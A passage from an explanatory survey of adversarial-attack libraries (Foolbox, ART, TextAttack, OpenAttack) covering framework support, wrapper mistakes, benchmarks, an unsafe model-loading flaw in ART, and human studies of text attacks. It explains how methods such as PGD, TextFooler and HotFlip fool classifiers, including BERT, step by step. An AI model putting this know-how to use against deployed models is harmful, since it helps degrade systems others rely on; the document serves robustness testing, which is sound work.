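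EagerPy therefore has many tests that run the same operations in each framework and compare the answers. The tests run automatically on every proposed change, and the developers accept the change only if every test passes. The tests also serve as the definitive list of the operations and options EagerPy supports.

Agreement between frameworks doesn't prove that an attack is correct. Foolbox 3.3.2 introduced AdamPGD, a version of PGD that was meant to choose its steps with the Adam optimiser but didn't. The developers had discovered the error by version 3.3.3. All three frameworks ran the same faulty code, so comparing their results would not have revealed the error. But one correction fixed the attack for users of all three, whereas correcting CleverHans's TensorFlow 2 code leaves its PyTorch and JAX versions unchanged.

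The AdamPGD fix also seems inconsistent with Foolbox's versioning policy. In the 2017 paper, the developers promised to raise the middle number for any change that could affect benchmark results or add functions, and told researchers that matching the first two numbers was enough for a fair comparison. But only the last number changed when version 3.3.1 fixed what ecosyste.ms lists as a serious bug in the salt-and-pepper noise attack, 3.3.2 added two attacks, and 3.3.3 repaired AdamPGD. As with CleverHans, a paper should give the full version number.

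### Is it faster?

Rauber and colleagues call Foolbox 3 the first attack library that is both fast and framework-independent. They say the old version was slow because its design was framework-agnostic, and that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which also uses NumPy, is slow for the same reason. But their paper includes no timings. The EagerPy paper says the translation layer adds "virtually no computational overhead" and includes no timings either.

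The developers added a basic comparison of Foolbox 1, 2 and 3 to the code repository with version 3.2.0. The package's page describes version 3 as "much faster" than both predecessors but gives no figures.

The rewrite very likely made attacks faster, since it removed two copies per step and moved the remaining arithmetic to the GPU. The size of the speedup must depend on the model. In a big network, the forward and backward passes take most of the time, and they probably gained more from the move from single images to batches than from the move away from NumPy. In a very small network, copying and CPU arithmetic take a larger share of the time, but so does EagerPy's extra Python code.

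### What version 3 left behind

The documentation for Foolbox 3 lists wrappers for PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and NumPy models. It no longer lists Theano, Lasagne, MXNet or `CompositeModel`, so a tester who wants to use gradients from another model has to reimplement that last wrapper. Someone with an old static-graph TensorFlow model is better off with Foolbox 2.4.0, the last release before the rewrite.

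The NumPy wrapper accepts any function that turns an array of inputs into an array of outputs. A tester can wrap a web service or a converted phone model and use attacks that need only scores or labels. PGD won't work with this wrapper, because NumPy has no automatic differentiation.

An attack in Foolbox 3 can use only the operations that EagerPy translates. The model can use any layers because it runs in its own framework. If an attack needs an operation that EagerPy lacks, its author can unwrap the native tensor and call the framework directly, but that part of the attack then works only in that framework.

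Foolbox also depends on EagerPy being kept up to date, and neither project has changed much lately. EagerPy's latest version, 0.30.0, was released by Rauber and colleagues on 8 August 2021. The EagerPy page lists PyTorch 1.4.0 and TensorFlow 2.1.0 as the versions used in its tests. Foolbox's latest release, 3.3.4, was more than two years old in June 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* page for the Foolbox repository shows no commits, new issues or proposed changes in the preceding year. Jonas Rauber wrote about 70% of Foolbox's 1,437 commits and also owns the EagerPy repository, so both projects have depended heavily on one person.

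If a new release of JAX or PyTorch removes a function that EagerPy calls, attacks that rely on it will fail until someone fixes EagerPy. They usually fail with an error message, which is better than running in a weakened form without warning. In the meantime, a tester can install older versions of the libraries, although a recent model may not run on them.

People still use Foolbox. It had 13,827 downloads from the Python Package Index in one month of 2026, though automated installations inflate such figures. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* includes Foolbox as one of three interchangeable implementations of PGD, partly so that testers can check one against another.

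### The array API standard and Keras 3

Since the rewrite, the frameworks' own developers have narrowed some of the gaps that EagerPy was written to bridge. The Python array API standard, first published in 2021, specifies common names and behaviour for array operations. NumPy and JAX follow it closely, and a small package called array-api-compat covers most of the remaining differences in PyTorch. TensorFlow hasn't adopted it. Under the standard, the part of a PGD step that follows the gradient takes two lines:

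```python
xp = array_namespace(x)    # from array-api-compat
x = xp.clip(x + alpha * xp.sign(g), x0 - eps, x0 + eps)
```

`xp` is whichever library `x` belongs to, so the tensor needs no wrapper and the data stays on the GPU. The standard has no function for computing gradients, so `g` has to come from somewhere else. The standard therefore covers the routine part of EagerPy's job but not the part that Rauber and colleagues found hardest.

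Keras 3, released in 2023, makes the model portable rather than the attack library. Developers build a model from Keras layers and choose TensorFlow, JAX or PyTorch to run it. A tester can load a saved Keras model with PyTorch underneath, even if it was trained in JAX, and the result is an ordinary PyTorch module that PyTorch attacks can differentiate. Keras loads the weights itself, which avoids most of the mistakes people make when copying a model by hand. It is still worth comparing the scores from the two frameworks before trusting the attack.

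This works only for models built entirely from Keras's portable parts. A model written directly in PyTorch or JAX doesn't benefit, and a Keras model with a custom layer that calls TensorFlow functions still runs only in TensorFlow. Keras 3 also can't fully replace EagerPy in attack code. It has a common set of array operations, but computing an input gradient still requires the chosen framework's own function.

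A developer starting a multi-framework attack library today could replace EagerPy, a translation layer that has had no release since 2021, with a short gradient function for each framework and the array API for everything else. For PyTorch and JAX, the developer could still write each attack only once, as in Foolbox. TensorFlow models would need either a small adapter or, if built from portable Keras layers, a move to PyTorch or JAX.

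## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: a wrapper for every framework

IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018. Like the first Foolbox, it puts each model in a wrapper that takes and returns NumPy arrays, and its developers kept this interface after Foolbox's developers dropped theirs in 2020. Going through NumPy makes ART somewhat slower, but it lets ART test models built without PyTorch or TensorFlow. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) list wrappers for TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and MXNet, for the general machine-learning library scikit-learn, and for XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which build gradient-boosted trees (models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees). Another wrapper accepts any Python function that returns predictions.

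IBM Research's post on version 1.4 of the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* says this wide support is meant partly to prevent framework lock-in. ART largely prevents lock-in for the older attacks, but many of the newer ones work only in PyTorch.

### Four kinds of attack

Since version 1.4, ART has covered four kinds of attack. Evasion attacks are the only kind that produces adversarial examples. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data. Extraction attacks copy a model by sending it queries. Inference attacks reveal information about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record. IBM Research points out that if everyone in the data has a disease, learning that a person's record was included could reveal that they have it.

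ART also includes defences, such as adversarial training and compressing images before the model classifies them. Its metrics include empirical robustness, which measures how large a change an attack needs to fool the model. Catal and Günther (2024), in *AdvSecureNet*, counted 60 attacks and 37 defences in ART, compared with 31 attacks and no defences in Foolbox.

### How an attack states what it needs

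ART calls a wrapped model an estimator. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators* page describes a base class that can make predictions and knows the valid range of the inputs. Small additional classes, called mixins, each add an ability:

- `LossGradientsMixin` adds `loss_gradient`, which returns the input gradient that FGSM and PGD use.
- `ClassGradientsMixin` adds `class_gradient`, which returns a separate gradient for each class. DeepFool uses these to find the nearest border between classes.
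- `NeuralNetworkMixin` adds access to the hidden layers.
- `DecisionTreeMixin` adds `get_trees`, which returns the trees themselves.

Every attack has a list of the classes it requires, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks* page documents a function that checks an estimator against the list. In the code, the lists look like this:

```python
class FastGradientMethod(EvasionAttack):
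    _estimator_requirements = (BaseEstimator, LossGradientsMixin)

class HopSkipJump(EvasionAttack):
    _estimator_requirements = (BaseEstimator, ClassifierMixin)
```

`FastGradientMethod` is ART's version of FGSM. It accepts a wrapped PyTorch or TensorFlow network, or a logistic regression model from scikit-learn. Scikit-learn has no automatic differentiation, but the gradient of logistic regression has a simple formula, so ART's developers wrote it into the wrapper. For the two-input classifier with weights (2, −1), the wrapper gives the same gradient that PyTorch would, (−0.85, 0.43).

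Gradient-boosted trees have no useful gradient because their output changes only when an input crosses one of the trees' thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a tester passes such a model to `FastGradientMethod`, ART stops with an error, which is much better than running an attack that can't work and reporting that the model is robust. The tester can instead use HopSkipJump, a faster successor to the Boundary Attack that needs only predicted labels.

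ART has an attack for single scikit-learn decision trees that reads the thresholds directly. If the tree splits on whether a value is above 0.5, the attack can move an input from 0.4 to 0.501, just enough to cross the threshold.

### From a PyTorch model to a NumPy result

A tester with a PyTorch image classifier wraps it and runs FGSM as follows:

```python
# ART with PyTorch
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
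    model=model,
    loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(3, 224, 224),
    nb_classes=1000,
    channels_first=True,
    clip_values=(0, 1),
    preprocessing=(mean, std),
)
attack = FastGradientMethod(classifier, eps=8/255)
result = attack.generate(x=images, y=labels)
```

`images` and `labels` are NumPy arrays. `generate` processes them in batches of 32 by default and calls the wrapper's `loss_gradient` on each batch. The wrapper converts the batch to a PyTorch tensor, subtracts `mean`, divides by `std` and returns the input gradient as a NumPy array, much as the first Foolbox did. The attack then takes the FGSM step in NumPy and clips the images to the range in `clip_values`.

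The wrapper normalises the images internally, so the gradient and ε both refer to the images as the tester supplied them. To attack a Keras model, the tester replaces `PyTorchClassifier` with `KerasClassifier` and adjusts its arguments, leaving the last two lines unchanged.

If the tester leaves out `labels`, ART uses the model's own predictions instead. As in CleverHans 2.1.0, the attack can then change a misclassified image so that the model classifies it correctly.

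### Mistakes in the wrapper's settings

ART can't verify most of the settings that the tester has to give the wrapper, so a wrong one often produces a wrong result without an error message. The input range causes the most trouble because some models take pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, and ART, unlike Foolbox, doesn't rescale ε to match.

Suppose a tester copies ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, from a paper whose images run from 0 to 1. If the tester's own images run from 0 to 255, the right setting is ε = 8. With the copied value, the attack can move a pixel from 100 to no more than 100.031, and saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds this back to 100, which removes the attack. Almost every attack fails, so a model with no defences looks robust.

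The opposite mistake makes a robust model look hopeless. With ε = 8 and images from 0 to 1, the attack can turn any image into any other. Measured in the 255 steps of an 8-bit colour value, each ε allows the following change:

| ε | Images from 0 to 1 | Images from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 8 steps | 0.03 steps |
| 0.3 | 76.5 steps | 0.3 steps |
| 8 | the whole range | 8 steps |
| 10 | the whole range | 10 steps |

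ART's default perturbation limits assume different pixel scales. The *art.attacks.evasion* page lists a default of 0.3 for FGSM and PGD, which makes sense for MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 but is almost ten times the usual limit for colour photographs. The universal perturbation attack, which looks for one change that fools the model on many images, has a default of 10, which makes sense only for pixel values from 0 to 255.

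Audio has the same problem. Two attacks on speech recognition start with ε = 2,000, which assumes sound stored as 16-bit integers. If the samples are scaled to between −1 and 1, the tester must divide ε by 32,768, which gives about 0.06.

A tester who changes ε should also change the step size. PGD's default step of 0.1 is more than three times a budget of 8/255, so a single step would take a pixel to the edge of the budget, and PGD would lose the advantage of its many small steps.

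#### Preprocessing

HEART, a library built on ART, has an example for a model that needs its inputs divided by 255. It sets `clip_values=(0, 255)` and `preprocessing=(0.0, 255)`, so the wrapper subtracts nothing and divides by 255. The tester can then supply ordinary 8-bit images and set ε = 8.

If the tester forgets the preprocessing, the model receives inputs unlike its training data and misclassifies many of them before the attack begins. Counting these errors as successful attacks makes the attack look stronger than it is.

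Normalising the images before giving them to ART causes subtler errors. A common normalisation for photographs subtracts 0.485 from each red value and divides by 0.229. On this scale, ε = 8/255 lets the attack change a red value by only 1.8/255 of its original range, so the attack is too weak. But if the tester also leaves `clip_values` at (0, 1), ART raises every below-average red value to the average, which damages the image far beyond the budget. The first error lowers the success rate and the second raises it, so the tester can't tell from the rate which one matters more.

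#### Channel order and logits

ART's `channels_first` setting specifies whether an image's colour channels come before or after its height and width. An array with its dimensions in the wrong order usually causes an error, because a layer built for three channels receives 224 channels. If the array is right but the setting is wrong, there may be no error. FGSM isn't affected because it treats all the elements alike, but Square Attack changes square blocks of pixels and would treat the three colour channels as three rows of the image.

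The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation recommends giving attacks the model's logits where possible. When a model is confident, its logits can change substantially with little effect on its probabilities. If the gap between two logits falls from 10 to 8, the probability of the leading class falls only from 0.99995 to 0.99966.

PyTorch's `CrossEntropyLoss` also takes logits and converts them to probabilities. If the model already outputs probabilities, the conversion happens twice, and with two classes the loss then stays between about 0.31 and 1.31, however wrong the model is. The gradients also shrink, and PGD may stall. SimBA, a score-based attack, is an exception to the advice because it requires probabilities, so a tester who runs both SimBA and PGD may need two wrappers for the same model.

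The tester can catch most of these mistakes by running the clean images through the wrapper, comparing the accuracy with the model's known accuracy, and measuring the largest difference between `images` and `result`. Another useful check is to run the attack once with a very large ε. If accuracy doesn't fall to about zero, the attack isn't working.

### How many attacks work with every framework?

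ART's documentation lists 56 evasion attacks, counting separate versions of the same attack. They have the following requirements:

| Requirement | Attacks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | 11 | HopSkipJump, Square Attack |
| Loss or class gradients | 15 | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool |
| A neural network | 8 | Pixel Attack |
| An object detector or speech recogniser | 4 | DPatch |
| A model from one particular library | 15 | Composite Adversarial Attack |
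| A PyTorch or TensorFlow 2 model | 1 | Shadow Attack |
| No stated requirement | 2 | Laser Attack |

Only 11 of the 56 attacks accept any classifier. Three of these, AutoAttack and the two universal perturbation attacks, run gradient attacks by default, so someone testing a tree model has to choose different attacks for them to run. The other eight use only the model's predictions, and four of those, including HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, need just the predicted label.

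At least four of the attacks that require a neural network also use only its predictions. One of them shifts and rotates the image until the label changes. ART has a wrapper for these attacks too, which presents a prediction function as a neural network. At least 12 attacks can therefore test a model behind a web service, so the complaint that attack libraries offer only white-box attacks is wrong about both ART and Foolbox.

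ART also covers a wider range of tasks than Foolbox. It has attacks on object detectors, object trackers, speech recognisers, video classifiers and malware detectors, but many of them exist for only one framework.

### New attacks "in PyTorch"

Of the 15 attacks that need a particular library, eight need PyTorch, five need TensorFlow, one needs scikit-learn and one needs GPy, a library for Gaussian processes. Seven of the 15 are framework-specific versions of attacks that also have a general version, such as PGD. The scikit-learn and GPy attacks depend on how those kinds of model work, so no wrapper could extend them to a neural network. The other six, four for PyTorch and two for TensorFlow, are unavailable to a tester only when the model was built in a different framework.

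The number has probably changed since, because the documentation is behind the releases. It lacks two attacks that ART's developers added in version 1.19.0, and it still lists ShapeShifter, an object-detector attack whose settings include optimisers from TensorFlow 1. The developers probably removed ShapeShifter when they dropped support for TensorFlow 1.

Recent additions favour PyTorch. The release notes for version 1.17.0, as reproduced by Safety CLI, list the Composite Adversarial Attack and a new form of adversarial training, both "in PyTorch". Version 1.19.0 added a detector for adversarial examples, also "in PyTorch", according to NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* page. Defences that change how a model trains are even more one-sided than the attacks. The documentation lists nine, and six are for PyTorch only.

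The Composite Adversarial Attack shows why an attack in ART can be tied to one framework, even though the library was designed to support many. The attack changes an image's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation as well as its individual pixels. Choosing the best hue requires the gradient of the loss with respect to hue. ART's wrapper supplies the gradient for each pixel, but a developer would still have to work out by hand how every pixel depends on the hue. In PyTorch, the developer can use ready-made image operations from Kornia, a computer-vision library, and PyTorch will compute the full gradient automatically. A version for every framework was possible, but it would have taken much more work.

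Even an attack with a general version can behave differently depending on the framework. ART's adversarial patch attack creates a sticker that makes a model misclassify any scene containing it. In the general version, the tester can choose the patch's size only for a TensorFlow 2 model. For any other framework, ART makes the patch as large as the image. A PyTorch user has to know that a separate PyTorch version exists. That version has settings for the patch's shape and position that the TensorFlow version lacks.

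Each version also has to be fixed separately, as in CleverHans 4. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.1* page lists a fix to the PyTorch version of PGD, which had failed to move some data to the device running the model. The NumPy and TensorFlow versions didn't need this fix.

### AdvSecureNet's speed comparison

Melih Catal and Manuel Günther of the University of Zurich compared ART's speed with that of several other libraries when they introduced AdvSecureNet, their own PyTorch library. They attacked a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 images, on a machine with eight GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. These are the times in minutes on one card, with 20 steps for PGD:

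| Library | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AdverTorch | 0.19 | 3.63 |
| CleverHans | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| Foolbox | 0.38 | 3.67 |
| AdvSecureNet | 0.40 | 3.48 |
| ARES | 0.45 | 3.05 |
| ART | 0.82 | 11.0 |

ART was the slowest at both attacks and took three times as long as Foolbox for PGD. Copying images to and from NumPy can't explain much of this. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and at 10 gigabytes a second, copying them would account for only a few seconds of the extra seven minutes. Small batches might explain more. ART's default batch of 32 images is too small to keep a graphics card busy with images this size, but Catal and Günther's paper doesn't give the batch sizes or specify which of ART's versions of PGD they timed.

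These benchmarks come from the AdvSecureNet paper, which is a reason for caution because AdvSecureNet competes with the other five libraries. However, the single-GPU results don't consistently favor it. Three libraries were faster at FGSM, and ARES was faster at PGD. ART was also slightly faster at adversarial training on CIFAR-10, taking 4.87 minutes for one pass through the data compared with AdvSecureNet's 5.07. AdvSecureNet's main advantage is that it can spread an attack over several GPUs, which cut its PGD time to 1.78 minutes on seven.

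Foolbox's developers published no timings for EagerPy's overhead. The figures also suggest that this overhead is small, since Foolbox took only about 1% longer than AdverTorch for PGD, although it took twice as long for FGSM.

Taking 11 minutes instead of 4 hardly matters for a single test, but it matters more for someone comparing dozens of models. In either case, an attack's strength is more important than its speed, and Cinà and colleagues got weak results from ART's version of one attack.

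### The latest release and a flaw in loading models

The latest release is 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. The toolbox had 27,716 downloads in one month of 2026, about twice as many as Foolbox.

ART dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet in version 1.20.0, along with the attacks written only for them, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page. It still supports PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn, GPy and the three gradient-boosting libraries. The front page of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation still lists both removed frameworks, so someone with an old TensorFlow 1 model may install the current version without realizing that they need 1.19.1 or earlier.

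JAX isn't on the list of supported libraries. A JAX user can wrap the model as a prediction function, which leaves attacks without access to its gradients, or write an estimator whose `loss_gradient` method calls `jax.grad`.

*CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in May 2026, describes a security flaw in every version of ART up to 1.20.1. The flaw is in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on clusters of computers. The component loads a PyTorch model file with `torch.load` but doesn't set `weights_only=True`, the option that restricts the file to harmless data. Without that option, Python code in the file can run as soon as the component loads it. An attacker who can put a file where the component loads models from can therefore take over the machine that runs the test. OpenCVE's *CVE 2026 31229*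 (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

People who use ART without Kubeflow don't run this component. PyTorch also made the restriction the default in version 2.6, so the danger is probably greatest with older versions. But professional testers often receive models from strangers, and loading an untrusted file by hand with the restriction off is just as dangerous. They should ask for the weights in a format that can't contain code, such as safetensors, or open the file on an isolated machine.

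## TextAttack: attacks on text that need only a prediction function

Most attacks in CleverHans, Foolbox and ART assume that an input is a set of numbers and that a small change to any of them gives another valid input, which isn't true of text. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a framework can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. But the attacker has to submit words, and almost no list of numbers corresponds to a word.

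Suppose a model's embeddings have two numbers each, with "perfect" at (1.0, 0.2), "great" at (0.9, 0.1) and "spotless" at (0.2, 0.6). The gradient at "perfect" is (−0.5, 0.3). FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the embedding to (0.9, 0.3), which isn't the embedding of any word. The nearest word is still "perfect", so rounding to it restores the original sentence. A larger step can reach a different word, but the gradient only gives a direction that raises the loss, so the new word may not be a synonym.

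Text also has no obvious counterpart to ε. A photograph can look the same after every pixel has changed by 8/255, but two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Attacks on text usually require the new sentence to keep the original's meaning instead, which is much harder to check. In one of the paper's examples, an attack replaces "hardly memorable" with "just memorable" in a film review, and the classifier's prediction changes from negative to positive. This counts as a successful attack, although the new prediction is arguably correct.

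This is why the tasks a library supports limit its use as much as the frameworks it supports. Foolbox can't properly test a sentiment classifier, even one built in a framework it supports, because it has no way to propose synonyms or check grammar. Language tasks also differ from each other. A translation model has no single correct label to move away from, and a model that finds names labels every word. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) lists separate English-only libraries for named entities (SeqAttack) and question answering (RobustQA).

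### Four interchangeable parts

TextAttack, which researchers mainly at the University of Virginia released in 2020, is a library for attacking language models. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, build every attack from four parts. TextFooler, a well-known attack that replaces words with synonyms, uses the following:

| Part | Job | TextFooler's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Decides whether the attack has succeeded | Any wrong label |
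| Transformation | Proposes changes | Swap a word for one with a similar embedding |
| Constraints | Reject unacceptable changes | Similar word, same part of speech, similar sentence |
| Search method | Chooses which changes to try | Most important words first |

TextFooler finds synonyms using a separate set of embeddings, whose makers adjusted them to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. To compare whole sentences, it uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. The closer the cosine similarity of two vectors is to 1, the closer the sentences' meanings are supposed to be.

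A researcher can replace one part of an attack and keep the rest. For example, to turn TextFooler into an attack on a translation model, the researcher supplies a goal function that rewards changing every word of the translation. The library came with 16 ready-made attacks, called recipes, and its package page now lists 21. Eighteen of them are for classification or entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

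### Counting the queries

Morris and colleagues show TextFooler attacking the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier based on the widely used language model BERT rates it 99% positive. After TextFooler replaces "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier rates it 100% negative.

The search might go as follows, with invented scores except in the first and last rows:

| Query | Sentence | Positive score |
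|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect performance by the actor | 0.99 |
| 2 | performance by the actor | 0.70 |
| 3 | Perfect by the actor | 0.96 |
| 4 | Perfect performance by the | 0.98 |
| 5 | Flawless performance by the actor | 0.97 |
| 6 | Ideal performance by the actor | 0.91 |
| 7 | Spotless performance by the actor | 0.00 |

Queries 2 to 4 each leave out one word to measure its importance. The attack skips "by" and "the" because the recipe doesn't allow changes to such common words. Leaving out "perfect" lowers the score most, so the attack tries synonyms for it first. The transformation might also propose "perfection", but the part-of-speech constraint would reject it without querying the classifier. If none of the synonyms had changed the label, the attack would have kept the one with the lowest score and moved on to "performance".

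Real attacks need more queries than this but far fewer than the 301,056 needed to compute a numerical gradient for one colour photograph. In tests on short film reviews, TextFooler's search averaged 77 queries. A genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered sentences and combines the best ones, averaged 3,226 under the same constraints but raised the success rate only from 91% to 95%.

Such searches often try the same sentence more than once, so TextAttack stores the model's predictions for reuse. Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020), in a second paper titled *TextAttack*, measured the effect on an attack that averaged 3,745 queries per sentence. Stored predictions covered an average of 3,080 of these, leaving 665 for the model to process.

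### A wrapper with one required function

None of the steps in that search needs a gradient or even a tensor. The attack sends sentences and gets scores back, as do the score-based attacks on other kinds of data in the next section. TextAttack's model wrapper therefore has only one required function:

```python
class MyWrapper(ModelWrapper):
    def __call__(self, texts):         # a list of strings
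        return my_model.scores(texts)  # a list of scores for each string

attack = TextFoolerJin2019.build(MyWrapper())
```

TextAttack originally took a model and its tokenizer, the code that splits text into the units the model reads, and tried to work out the right data format automatically. Morris, Yoo and Qi recall that this worked for PyTorch and TensorFlow models, but exceptions kept appearing. Some TensorFlow models took plain strings and had no tokenizer, and some scikit-learn models expected a table. In the new design, the wrapper handles all of this, and the attack has no access to how the model splits up the text.

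The TextAttack documentation lists ready-made wrappers for PyTorch, Hugging Face, TensorFlow and scikit-learn models. Another wrapper sends each text to a web address and reads the scores from the reply, so the tester doesn't need to know what framework the model uses. The list has no JAX wrapper, but a JAX user can write one in a few lines and run 19 of the 21 recipes, all except the two that need gradients.

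The wrapper is also harder to get wrong than ART's, since strings have no pixel range or channel order to set. But the tester has to return the scores in the same order as the dataset's labels. A wrong order is easy to notice because the model will seem to misclassify nearly every original sentence.

### Recipes and constraints that depend on a framework

One of those two recipes is HotFlip, which uses the gradient to choose a replacement word. It considers only moves from one word to another, so it never lands between words. For each candidate, it subtracts the old embedding from the new one and multiplies the result by the gradient to estimate how much the loss would rise. In the two-number example, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the embedding by (−0.8, 0.4), for an estimated rise of 0.52. Replacing it with "great" gives only 0.02. HotFlip needs only one backward pass to rank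 every word in the vocabulary at every position.

TextAttack's version of HotFlip is written in PyTorch and needs direct access to the model's embeddings. It also accepts only one class of model, TextAttack's own LSTM classifier (an older type of network that reads a text word by word), and raises an error for anything else. The reason given in the source code is that the gradient for an individual word requires a tokenizer that works in whole words. BERT's tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces, so a PyTorch user with a BERT model can't run HotFlip either.

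The other recipe, A2T, uses gradients to rank words by importance. It relies on an optional wrapper function, `get_grad`, which exists for PyTorch and Hugging Face models. TextAttack's TensorFlow model wrapper doesn't implement the function, so calling it raises an error.

Constraints can also require a particular framework, whichever one the target model uses. Five recipes, including TextFooler, use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to compare sentences, and TextAttack runs that encoder in TensorFlow. TensorFlow is an optional extra in TextAttack, so someone who wants to run TextFooler on a PyTorch model has to install a second framework just to check the sentences. The tester could use a PyTorch sentence encoder instead, but different sentences would pass the check, and the results would no longer be comparable with published TextFooler results.

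Constraints and transformations also tie an attack to a particular language. Morris, Yoo and Qi adapt one recipe to French by replacing its English thesaurus in a few lines of code, which is possible only because a French thesaurus already exists in a suitable format. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* describes a system for Tibetan whose developers had to build a robustness benchmark from scratch.

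### OpenAttack's looser design

TextAttack's four fixed parts suit attacks that change a sentence word by word, but not those that rewrite the whole sentence, because these have no list of individual swaps to search through. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) give this as a main reason for building a second library, *OpenAttack*. It lets each attack use its own search structure and shares only the common tools. OpenAttack supported both English and Chinese from early on.

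Its model wrapper, `Victim`, has separate functions for the gradient, the scores and the predicted label, and the tester writes only those the attack needs. Of the library's 15 attacks, three require gradients, one can use either gradients or scores, seven need scores, two need only the label, and two don't query the model while changing the text. So 12 of the 15 can run without gradients, a higher share than in the early Foolbox (11 of 20).

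Zeng and colleagues ran all 15 attacks on a BERT sentiment classifier, using 1,000 sentences it had classified correctly and at most 500 queries per sentence. TextFooler succeeded on 90% of the sentences, while HotFlip, the most successful of the attacks that require gradients, succeeded on 47%. At least in these implementations, gradients didn't give the attacker the large advantage they usually give with images.

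The success rates aren't a fair ranking, though, because the attacks had different constraints. One attack that generates whole new sentences succeeded 41% of the time, but many of its sentences were probably about something different from the originals. Their average similarity to the originals was only 0.26, compared with 0.87 for TextFooler.

### Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

Even 0.87 is only a model's estimate of similarity, so Morris and colleagues used human judges in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. For each combination of attack and dataset, they showed each of 100 successful examples, beside its original, to ten paid judges. The judges rated the statement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier genetic attack averaged 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

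The researchers then tightened TextFooler's constraints until judges generally did agree. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98 using a different encoder, and added a grammar checker. Most of the attack's success disappeared:

| Reviews | Meaning rating, before → after | Success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
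| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it alone brought the success rate on Yelp back up to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%. A tester can therefore make the same model look fragile or robust by changing one threshold. The low success rates don't prove robustness, since a strict threshold also rejects some good synonyms.

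An altered sentence is still a fair test if its correct label stays the same, even if it loses some of its meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether the label stays the same. They used TextAttack to run nine attacks on sentiment classifiers and had 378 people label a sample of the results without seeing the originals. The participants chose the correct label for 88.8% of unaltered texts and 71.9% of adversarial ones.

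The average combines very different figures for individual attacks. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly below that for unaltered texts, so most of its successes seem to be real mistakes by the model. For BAE and CLARE it was 55.4%, little better than chance. Both take their replacement words from a language model that fills in blanks, so they can change "the film was great" to "the film was terrible", because both words fit the blank equally well.

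Both recipes also use the Universal Sentence Encoder, which should have filtered out such swaps. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that a high score from this encoder did not guarantee similar meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found the usual checks on meaning and grammar "highly insufficient". A tester who uses these recipes should read a sample of the altered sentences before reporting a success rate.

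In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants thought a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21% of the unaltered ones. This suspicion is a serious problem for someone trying to get a fake review past human readers, but it matters less to a developer looking for errors in a classifier.

### Tables whose fields must stay consistent

Tabular data can also break an attack's assumptions. A record of network traffic might store its protocol in three columns, one each for TCP, UDP and ICMP, with a 1 in the correct column and 0 in the others. An image attack treats these as three independent numbers and may produce (0.7, 0.3, 0), which doesn't represent a valid protocol.

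Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, attacked a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical fields. CatBoost models provide no gradients, so the researchers had to leave out the Carlini & Wagner attack. The label-only attack HopSkipJump changed the model's prediction for 81.8% of 1,000 records, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1. When the researchers converted each result back to a valid record, the rate fell to 42.9%.

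Their tool, AURORA, reduces an attack's score if its records are invalid or too far from the originals. It cut the 81.8% to 0.12% and left the 42.9% unchanged. The 0.12% is a penalised score, not the share of records that were valid.

A2PM, an attack that follows rules the tester sets for each field, changed the model's answer for 89.2% of the records without any penalty, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model is robust. A2PM took 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. AURORA also scores the model's worst-case robustness out of 100, based on the most effective attacks. The model scored 73 with only the unconstrained attacks, which AURORA labels "robust", and 13 with A2PM and the constrained versions.

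## SecML and Counterfit: attacking a model through its outputs

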